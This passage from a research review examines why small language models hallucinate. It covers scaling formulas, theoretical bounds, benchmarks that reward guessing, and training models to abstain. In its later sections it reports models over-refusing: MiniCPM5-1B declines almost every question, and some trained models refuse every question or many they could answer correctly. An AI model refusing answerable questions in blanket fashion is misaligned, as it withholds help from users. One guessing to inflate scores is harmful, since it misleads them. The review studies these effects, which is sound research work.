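The knapsack theory describes a fully trained model, but a model can also lose rare facts during training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) proposes that training on frequent tasks changes the same parameters as training on rare ones. In a small model, these changes undo what the model learned from a rare example before it sees the next one. A larger model keeps part of what it learned and can build on it. Lu and colleagues saw an extreme case of this overwriting, in which a model that had memorised 21% of a set of company locations recalled none of them after learning book authors.

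How often a fact appears in the training data doesn't fully explain whether a model knows it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a 1-billion-parameter model during training. Over intervals of 20,000 training steps, the model forgot roughly 5% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in the interval and learned roughly 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

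A wrong answer does not prove that the model hasn't stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article up to the point where the fact appears. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without that text, two of them in reverse. For the fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club, a direct question is where the band first played, and a reverse question is which band first played there.

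In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they answered without reasoning first. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between popular and rare facts was 5 percentage points in storage and 21 in recall.

A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four, which makes storage look easier than recall. The surrounding text may also help a model guess. Even so, the large fall within one model family suggests that missing knowledge is the main problem for very small models, while large models more often fail to retrieve facts they have stored.

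Reasoning before answering can help a model recall facts it has stored. In models trained for reasoning, this recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored. A small model that has stored few facts therefore gains less from reasoning.

### A formula for size and rarity

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combined model size and topic rarity in a single formula. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which came from six fields and ranged from broad to narrow. In education, for example, the topics ranged from "education", with 5.9 million works in the OpenAlex database, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The researchers used these counts as a rough measure of how often each topic appears in training text.

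The models produced 8,913 references, and a program called SourceVerify looked for each one in scholarly databases. It compared the title, authors, year, publication and identifier, adding points for matches and subtracting them for contradictions. The researchers multiplied the result by a score for relevance to the topic to get a quality score from 0 to 1.

Four people checked 288 of the references and agreed with SourceVerify on 94.4% of ratings. Every disagreement involved a real work that the program had failed to confirm, and it never accepted an invented one. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the others did this check without his ratings.

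For 16 dense models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula gives these scores:

| Parameters | Climate change (1,222,665 works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
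|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The formula also shows how much larger a model must be to make up for a rarer topic. Quality stays the same if the increase in 1.48 log₁₀ *P* equals the decrease in 0.46 log₁₀ *S*, so

size ratio = (rarity ratio)^(0.46/1.48) = (rarity ratio)^0.31

To do equally well on a topic that is ten times rarer, a model must be about twice as large. Climate change has about 38,000 times as many works as rural dropout prevention, so a model must be 38,000^0.31, or about 27, times as large to do as well on rural dropout prevention. If a model with 8 billion parameters does well enough on climate change, the same performance on rural dropout prevention would require over 200 billion.

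Gu and colleagues' exponent implies a much steeper increase in model size, where a fact ten times rarer needs a model about seven times larger. The two results are compatible because Smith and colleagues counted works on a topic, not mentions of a fact. A topic with ten times as many papers has more papers to remember, but the best-known papers don't necessarily appear ten times as often.

Size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and size and topic together explain 60%. Smith and colleagues report that the share rises to between 74% and 94% within model families, but those fits cover only three to six models each. They also appear to use each model's average over all topics, which removes the variation between topics. The same kind of fit across all 16 models explains 79%, so fitting each family separately improves the prediction less than it seems.

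Much of the variation that size doesn't explain comes from training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, without reasoning, scored 0.05. The mixture-of-experts model gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.14. Size is still a good guide across many models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) found a similar link between size and knowledge of obscure facts in 93 open models.

### The signal-to-noise explanation

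Smith and colleagues suggest why the formula has this form. A model represents each concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has to store more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and recalling one concept also picks up traces of others. This is called superposition. In a space with *N* dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, so a larger model has less noise. A concept that appears often in training has a stronger signal, and the model recalls it if the signal is stronger than the noise. The account rests on three assumptions, in which *b*, *g* and *d* are unknown constants:

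- signal strength is proportional to (frequency of the concept)^*b*
- the number of usable dimensions is proportional to (number of parameters)^*g*
- the frequency of a concept is proportional to (number of works on the topic)^*d*

Dividing the signal by the noise and taking logarithms gives

log(signal/noise) = *bd* log *S* + (*g*/2) log *P* + constant

This has the same form as the expression inside the sigmoid. But the data can be used to estimate only the combined effect of the constants, not to confirm each assumption separately. Smith and colleagues also chose the sigmoid for convenience rather than deriving it. The knapsack theory also predicts that larger models store rarer facts, so a good fit does not show which explanation is right.

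The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, while those that the 405-billion-parameter base version recalled had a median of 806. The larger model could recall less famous work, which further supports the link with frequency.

The second assumption probably fails for the smallest models. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which only 22 were verifiable. In political science, eight of its nine references were to the same 1971 book, listed with different years. Qwen3 8B's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and every topic included a "Smith". These models had learned what a reference looks like but stored few real ones.

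### Why missing knowledge need not become a false answer

The instructions in that study encouraged models to invent references. They required ten references and prohibited commentary, so a model that could recall only three could not indicate this without breaking the rules. The low scores therefore show how little the small models could recall, but not how often they would invent references if allowed to abstain.

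When a model lacks a fact, it gives no possible answer a much higher probability than the others. If it has stored nothing about the birth city of one of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people, it gives each of the 200 cities a probability of about 1/200. If it has to name a city, it will be wrong about 199 times out of 200. A model with the same gap can respond "I don't know" if its developers trained it to abstain when no answer stands out.

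Such training probably explains why gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer false answers on SimpleQA than o4-mini, despite similar accuracy.

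## Does theory say that small models must make things up?

No theorem shows that small models must make things up. The best-known result shows that base models will make false statements about facts that are rare in their training text, but it applies equally to models of every size. Other results show that a model with too little memory must get some facts wrong if it has to answer every question. A model can avoid those errors by abstaining, but it then gives up some right answers and needs memory to recognise which facts it has stored.

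### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from anything else it has learned. One of their examples is a post about what someone had for lunch, where and why. They assumed ideal conditions, in which the training text contains no errors and the world doesn't change.

The argument uses the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact from the same source never appeared in training. Nobody can measure this directly, but Alan Turing devised a simple estimate, the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The estimate works because a fact removed at random from the training text is absent from the remaining text only if it appeared once. The share is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen fact is new compared with the rest of the text.

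Suppose that the once-seen share is 20%. About a fifth of future facts will then be new, so a model that imitates the source well must also produce new statements about a fifth of the time. It can't tell which new statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of its new statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

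F is the number of true facts, H the number of plausible falsehoods, and n the number of training documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities for groups of statements differ from how often those statements occur in the source. A model can be calibrated in this sense and still state confidence levels that don't match its accuracy. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

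The result gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear repeatedly in the training data or that follow rules, such as arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for models to invent academic references, because most real references appear many times. They suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause, which is a more likely explanation for the references that Llama 3.2 1B invented in the study by Smith and colleagues.

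### Writing a statement and judging one

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to question-answering models whose training text includes replies such as "I don't know". Their proof compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid.

Take all the plausible statements a model could write, and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The judging test draws half its statements from the training source, which contains only valid ones, and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise labels it an error. Kalai and colleagues proved that

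err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid?" test that the model gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors.
- δ is the difference between how often the model writes statements that it labels valid and how often the training source contains them.

The proof treats the two kinds of mistake in the test separately. If the model labels an error as valid, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice its share.

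The model can also label valid statements as errors. Suppose these statements make up 20% of the source, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, statements with probabilities below the threshold must also make up 20% of the model's output. Each valid statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of that 20% must be errors.

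Pretraining tends to keep δ small, for the same reason that it tends to make base models well calibrated.

One objection is that not everyone agrees on what hallucinations are, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) noted. The theorem avoids much of this dispute because it holds for any division into valid statements and errors, as long as the training text contains no errors. But it treats a biography with one wrong date as equally bad as one that is wrong throughout.

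### Birthdays as an example

Suppose a model answers questions about birthdays, and 20% of the birthday examples in its training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of future examples will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model can't tell the right date from a wrong one for these people, so on average it gets half of the judging test's questions about them wrong. Those mistakes alone give an error rate of about 10% on the whole test, and doubling it gives 20%.

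The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the once-seen share and N is the number of training examples. The fraction is 2/364 because each question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. With a billion examples and δ = 0, the bound is 19%. With a million examples it is about 8%, so "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large training sets.

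Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is just below 20% in this example. It memorises every birthday it has seen. For everyone else, it replies "I don't know" at the same rate as in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a model that imitates the text well also matches how often questions are answered in it.

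### Where model size matters

The once-seen bound contains no parameter count and holds for any training method. If a small and a large model learn from the same text and are equally well calibrated, the minimum error rate is the same for both. The bound therefore can't explain a gap between them. Training the small model on less text may leave it with more unseen facts, but that is an effect of the data.

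In practice, even very large models can make up facts they don't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has over 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The bound is a minimum, so a small model can still make more errors than a large one, for example by failing to store facts that appear several times. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to turn the bound into an equation for predicting error rates. They found that the best coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

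Kalai and colleagues have a separate bound for models that are too weak to represent the difference between right and wrong answers. Let G be the set of all judges that a given model design can produce, with any parameter values and any threshold. Let opt(G) be the lowest error rate that any of them can reach on the judging test. Then

err ≥ 2 × opt(G) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

The fraction is the largest number of valid replies to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For multiple-choice questions with one right answer, at least C options and no option to abstain, the bound is simpler and doesn't depend on calibration:

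err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

Their example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the two words before it. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of..." with "her mind" or "his mind". In both cases the model's only input is "out of", so it can't distinguish the sentences. Its error rate on the judging test is therefore at least 1/2, and with two options the bound is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. More training text can't help. If the model writes "her mind" 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time after "She" and 90% of the time after "He", which averages 50%.

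This bound can depend on size. A larger network of the same design can usually do everything a smaller one can, for instance by setting the extra parameters to zero, so its opt(G) is no higher and may be lower. But Kalai and colleagues don't calculate opt(G) for any modern model, so the theorem doesn't show that a model with a billion parameters is too weak for a particular task.

A model can also be weak for reasons other than size. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that the letter D appears two or three times in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which has the same base model, counted correctly by spelling out the word as it reasoned.

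### When memory is too small for the facts

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, put a memory limit directly into the theory. Their learner sees the answers to M out of N questions, and each answer is one of K equally likely options. It stores what it has seen in B bits and must then answer every question. Its error rate is at least

(M/N) × D(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The part after the plus sign comes from guessing about facts that the learner never saw, which extra memory can't prevent. D(r) is the lowest possible error rate on facts it did see if it has r bits for each. It is zero if r is at least log₂ K. Otherwise it is the value of D that solves

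r = log₂ K − D log₂(K − 1) + D log₂ D + (1 − D) log₂(1 − D)

If a fact has ten possible answers, storing it perfectly takes 3.32 bits. A learner with 160 bits of memory can store 50 such facts with an error rate of about 1%. If it has to store 500, it will get at least 65% of them wrong.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they taught random facts to models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained only a small add-on to each model, which limited the memory available for the new facts. The models made more errors on facts they had been trained on as the number of facts increased, and in Qwen3 8B a larger add-on delayed this rise in errors.

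B is a number of bits and not a number of parameters, so the theorem needs another step before it applies to a model of a given size. Suppose that a model sees the birthdays of a billion people and must answer a question about each. A birthday takes log₂ 365 = 8.5 bits. A 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits, so a minimum error rate based on 16 bits per parameter is proved. A minimum based on the 2 bits per parameter that models store in experiments is an inference, because no theorem rules out better storage:

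| Parameters | Proved minimum error | Inferred minimum error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.5% | 80% |
| 1 billion | 0% | 66% |
| 2 billion | 0% | 42% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 3.5% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 0% |

The claim that a 1-billion-parameter model must get many of these birthdays wrong therefore rests on the capacity experiments. A real model would probably make more errors than the inferred minimum, since it also needs parameters for language and reasoning. It could make fewer errors on facts that follow patterns, because it can store one rule in place of many separate answers.

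### Abstaining avoids the bounds, at a price

These results apply to models that imitate their training text or have to answer every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple program can avoid hallucination entirely by looking up answers in a fixed database, using a calculator for sums and replying "I don't know" to everything else. This works however small the database is. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, although other researchers have called them inevitable in general.

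Such a program imitates ordinary text poorly. In the birthday example with a billion training examples, a model that makes no errors must have a δ of at least 19%. This matters little to users, who want correct answers more than realistic text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* accepts that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Miao and Kearns reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it put more probability on facts it had learned well.

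However, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework depends mainly on how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. If it gives them any, it will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem while the model keeps producing such statements. This result also assumes that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, so it doesn't cover new statements that a model can work out by reasoning.

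Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, make the strongest objection to abstention as an easy way out. To abstain on the right questions, a model must recognise which facts it has stored, and that takes memory too. They assume an easy case in which the model may reject every statement it hasn't seen. It only has to separate a set of known facts from a much larger set of other plausible statements. If it accepts a share *a* of the facts and a share ε of the other statements, it needs at least

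a log₂(a/ε) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − ε))

bits per fact. A model that accepts every fact needs log₂(1/ε) bits for each, which is 6.6 bits if it wrongly accepts 1% of other statements. Halving that error rate costs one more bit per fact. With only 2.3 bits per fact, the model could accept every fact along with 20% of other statements, or it could accept half of the facts and 1% of other statements. Reducing false answers without more memory therefore means rejecting more facts that the model has seen.

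Guo and Li also worked out the best use of limited memory when training penalises a model according to the probability it gives to the right label. The best strategy is to give high confidence to every fact, the same high confidence to some false statements and zero confidence to the other false statements. The model's confidence then can't separate the facts from the false statements it rates highly. Guo and Li found this tendency in small networks trained on random strings and in language models fine-tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs).

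Returning to the billion birthdays, suppose that a model has 1 billion parameters and stores 2 bits in each. Wang and colleagues' main bound lets it recognise the people it has seen at no cost. If it must pay for recognition and may mistake 1% of other people for ones it has stored, each birthday takes about 8.5 + 6.6 = 15.2 bits. These are the inferred results of three strategies:

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
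|---|---|---|---|
| Compress all the birthdays and always answer | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Store some exactly, with free recognition | 23% | 0% | 77% |
| Store some exactly and pay for recognition | 13% | 1% | 86% |

A small model can therefore avoid nearly all false answers in this example, but it gives up more than half of the right answers it could have produced. A larger model faces the same trade-off only when its training data contains more facts than it can store. With 8 billion parameters, the model in the example could store all the birthdays exactly and still have room to recognise them.

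In practice, some small models reject unfamiliar names very reliably, as gpt-5-nano did with the invented species in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*. That result alone doesn't show how many real species the model would also reject.

### Why common tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Abstaining earns nothing, so it never scores better than guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking guide may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

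A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, the average score for a guess is

p − (1 − p)L

which is positive only if *p* is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, three points above 75% and nine points above 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are costly. When they scored models this way, GPT-5 mini did better than o4-mini, reversing the order by plain accuracy.

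Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds no answer. The incentive also discourages developers from using simple remedies, because making a model abstain when two of its answers disagreed lowered accuracy in GPT-5 and in leading models from three other companies.

Accuracy-only scoring provably favours guessing. The proof doesn't establish that this scoring explains why hallucinations persist, because that claim is about how developers choose and train models.

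The incentive to guess is probably stronger for small models, because they know fewer answers. On a test with four options per question, a model that knows 40% of the answers gains 15 percentage points by guessing the rest at random, while one that knows 90% gains 2.5. This is also an inference, and developers don't always follow the incentive, as OpenAI's cautious GPT-5 mini shows.

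## Can a small model be trained to say that it does not know?

Even models with one or two billion parameters can be trained to decline questions, and this sharply reduces their false answers. It is much harder to train a small model to decline only the questions it would get wrong. Many trained models also decline a large share of the questions they could have answered, and the effect of the training carries over only partly to new subjects.

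### When answering is worth the risk

The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests can also serve as training rewards. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention scores zero, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores (1 + λ)*p* − λ on average. Answering therefore scores more than abstaining, on average, only if *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). *TruthRL* (2025) uses a penalty of one point, which sets the threshold at 50%. To set a threshold of *t*, a developer needs a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). If abstaining scores *r* points instead of zero, the threshold becomes (λ + *r*)/(1 + λ).

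Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers has little effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) warned 11 leading models of penalties of up to 100 points. The models almost never abstained, even though the largest penalty meant that they should answer only when at least 99% sure.

On logic puzzles, Qwen3 1.7B gave about 15% wrong answers after training without a penalty for them, and under 2% after training with a one-point penalty. The model trained with the penalty abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it could solve.

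### Training a model to state its confidence

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train one model that could work with any threshold. They first picked a random threshold for each training question, put it in the prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The threshold had little effect on the model's behavior. The model abstained too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

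They then had the model write a confidence *s* with every answer and left the abstaining to software, which withholds the answer if *s* is below the user's threshold *t*. For training, they rescaled the rewards to +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which keeps the threshold at *t*. They averaged this reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The answer counts at thresholds up to *s*, and the abstention counts above it:

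reward = ±s + ∫ₛ¹ (2t − 1) dt = ±s + s − s²

A right answer earns 2*s* − *s*², where *s* is the model's stated confidence, and a wrong one loses *s*². If the true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is 2*ps* − *s*². This is highest when *s* equals *p*, so the model lowers its average reward if it overstates or understates its confidence.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B this way on maths problems only. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, and on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The ECE here is a smoothed version:

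| Model | BeyondAIME: right | AUROC | ECE | SimpleQA: right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B, after | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.70 | 0.43 | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.45 |

On maths, the trained model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than that of any larger model in the comparison. But Wu and colleagues only prompted the larger models for a confidence score, without training them to give one. The result shows the value of the training, and a large model might benefit from it just as much.

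The headline measure is also easy to misread, because the small model scores higher than GPT-5 but is less reliable. The measure is the logarithm of the factor by which abstaining improves the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. The small model scores about 0.8 and GPT-5 about 0.2. Assuming natural logarithms, the small model improves from about 0.7 right answers per wrong one to 1.5, while GPT-5 improves from 2.1 to 2.6.

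Wu and colleagues describe the small model's calibration error on SimpleQA as comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. It matches Gemini's, which is very high, but Grok 4's was clearly lower at 0.31. The published scores imply that, with a threshold of 50%, the trained model would still answer at least 40% of the questions wrongly, compared with at least 80% before training. This is a real improvement, but the trained model is still very unreliable.

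Wu and colleagues conclude that good calibration takes far less computation than high accuracy. They did not compare computing budgets, but their results fit the claim. Some extra training on maths improved the model's judgment of its factual answers without adding any facts, whereas matching GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA would take a model that stores far more facts.

### Is complete ignorance easier to recognise?

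Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that knows no Māori suggests that knowing when to say "I don't know" is easier for a model with very little knowledge than for one with partial knowledge. Wu and colleagues add that a model should find it hardest to judge its own answers when about 50% of them are correct. A model that would be right only 5% of the time can decline every question and make the correct decision 95% of the time.

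That argument is sound, but a model can follow it without recognising anything about a particular question. To keep answering the 5% of questions it knows, the model still has to distinguish them from the rest, and low accuracy doesn't help with that. The trained Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.90 on maths, where it was right 40% of the time, but only 0.70 on SimpleQA, where it was right 6% of the time. Ignorance alone doesn't make a model cautious either: before training, the same model was wrong on 94% of SimpleQA questions and still reported high confidence.

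### MiniCPM5

The clearest example of blanket caution is MiniCPM5-1B, a one-billion-parameter model that the Chinese lab OpenBMB released in May 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026), it scored −1 on the AA-Omniscience index, while other models with fewer than two billion parameters scored between −70 and −89. It did so by declining the vast majority of the questions. On Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, it later had the lowest conditional hallucination rate of any model, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%.

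The index and the conditional rate together imply that MiniCPM5-1B answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly. It scored below 0, the score a model would get by answering "I don't know" to every question.

On OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user asked whether it was a mistake that the model ranked above the best commercial ones. The user called it almost ideal for retrieving knowledge and offered to add the result to the model's description. The developers replied that it was not necessarily a mistake, but that many of the questions are too hard for a model of this size. They added that a small model can get a low hallucination rate by refusing often, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy and the share of questions answered. For that reason, they had left the result out of the description.

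The next model, MiniCPM5-2B, has 2.6 billion parameters and is less extreme. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it attempts 29% of the questions and gets 8% of all questions right. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | at most about 1% | about 1% | −1 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | −12 |
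| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | 69% | −53 |

MiniCPM5-2B gives half as many right answers as Qwen3.5 9B and less than a third as many wrong ones. When it answers, it is right about 28% of the time, compared with 19% for Qwen3.5 9B, so its refusals probably remove more wrong answers than right ones. But answering raises the index only when a model is right more than 50% of the time, so by that standard MiniCPM5-2B still answers too often. It ranks below MiniCPM5-1B even though it is more useful.

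### How penalties can silence a model

Training can also produce blanket refusal by accident. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how. Let *a* be the probability that a model answers a question instead of abstaining. With a penalty of λ, each training step changes the model's tendency to answer in proportion to

a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)p − λ]

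If the model would lose points overall by answering every training question, most training steps lower *a*. The same parameters control the tendency to answer all questions, so *a* also falls on questions that the model knows. Once *a* is close to zero, a(1 − a) is too, and the model learns almost nothing from its rewards. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull contains the same factor, so it also weakens.

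Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with 500 easy questions kept out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1%. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. Removing the rewards for the hard training questions prevented this drop. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering as quickly but began again after more than 6,000 steps, though that was a single run.

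Other researchers have seen similar failures. Mohamadi and colleagues' 1.7B model refused every question when the penalty was 20 points, and *KARL* (2026) describes an early "abstention trap" in Llama 3.1 8B. Small models are probably more at risk, because they get more training questions wrong and so more often lose points by answering.

Another problem is that a common training method can remove the effect of the penalty's size. The method samples a group of *G* responses to each question and divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If only one response is an answer and the rest are abstentions, that answer's adjusted reward is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. In such groups, a developer who sets a penalty of 4.5 points to get a threshold of 82% in effect gets 50%.

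Che and colleagues propose a remedy close to Wu and colleagues' method. The model answers every question in training and learns a separate confidence score, and software applies the threshold afterwards. With this method, the 1.5B model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%.

### Right answers lost to caution

A moderate penalty can reduce wrong answers while losing few right ones. Mohamadi and colleagues' version of Qwen3.5 4B trained without a penalty got 88.6% of hard maths problems right and 11.4% wrong. A one-point penalty cut wrong answers to 6.3% and right answers only to 87.6%. A ten-point penalty cut wrong answers to 2.8%, but right answers fell to about 63%. Going from one point to ten lost about seven right answers for every error avoided, which makes sense only where errors are very harmful.

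*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a much worse trade-off in two models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, tuned to abstain. On a test of 1,000 questions, some of them unanswerable, tuning raised correct abstention on the unanswerable questions to about 90%, from 36% for the smaller model and 57% for the larger. But the tuned models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, and their accuracy on these questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger.

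The 3B model's refusals also did little to single out the questions it would have got wrong. It refused 395 answerable questions, and its untuned version got 43% of those right, compared with 49% of all answerable questions. Another 3B model, from *Abstain-R1* (2026), lost only about four points of accuracy. *Abstain-R1* also reports that this model handles unanswerable questions as well as or better than much larger models that were not trained to abstain.

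A lower error rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has become better at choosing when to abstain, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare methods at the same share of questions answered. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using TruthRL's reward, then compared them with the original models combined with a filter that withheld an answer when repeated samples disagreed.

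The original models would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions on which the trained models abstained, and on 84.6% of those for which the filter withheld an answer. The training made the models better at answering but no better than the filter at choosing which answers to withhold. Training a model only for accuracy and then adding a different filter, which reads the model's hidden states, gave an error rate 1.5 points lower on average than TruthRL's.

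A filter is also easier to adjust, because the user only has to change a number. Zhang and colleagues retrained the TruthRL models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining, which should set the threshold for answering at 25%, 50% and 75%, but in eight of nine cases the share of questions answered varied by less than five points.

### New subjects and new formats

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for Qwen3 14B on questions from TriviaQA. Training three copies took less than two hours in total on one small machine. On new TriviaQA questions, the filter let through 31% of answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. A simpler filter based on P(True) let through 20%, of which 23% were wrong.

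Terven and colleagues then used the filter unchanged on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine:

| Required confidence | Errors that still make answering worthwhile | Errors on TriviaQA | Errors on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | below 35% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| 85% | below 15% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

On NQ-Open, the model would have scored better by never answering. The software's strict marking accounts for some of the errors, since a check of 150 responses found 40 correct ones marked wrong. Correcting those 40 raised the score almost to that of never answering. In earlier experiments, two 1.7-billion-parameter models trained to abstain also scored slightly below zero on both tests.

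Trained caution can also depend on the format of the question. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, added refusal examples to the training text of small models. The models then chose a "cannot tell" option on up to 95% of science questions, although it was never the correct answer. Without that option, they answered the same questions as accurately as before, so they had learned to pick the option rather than to recognise what they didn't know.

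There is less evidence on the effect of rewording the prompt. Shen tried a second prompt on three models without abstention training. Their median stated confidence stayed between 90% and 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. Overconfidence therefore isn't specific to one prompt, but the test doesn't show whether models trained to abstain would still do so when the prompt is reworded.

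### Passing questions on with a guaranteed error rate

A system can pass a question to a person or a stronger model instead of leaving it unanswered. Shen's certified deferral rule puts a statistical limit on the error rate for questions the small model still answers itself.

The model first answers 200 practice questions and gives its confidence in each answer. Suppose that it keeps *n* answers above some threshold and that *k* of them are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound *U* is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

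Σ C(n, i) × Uⁱ × (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* answers out of *n*. A threshold passes if *U* is no higher than the target, and the rule uses the lowest threshold that passes. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so Shen divides the 5% by the number of thresholds.

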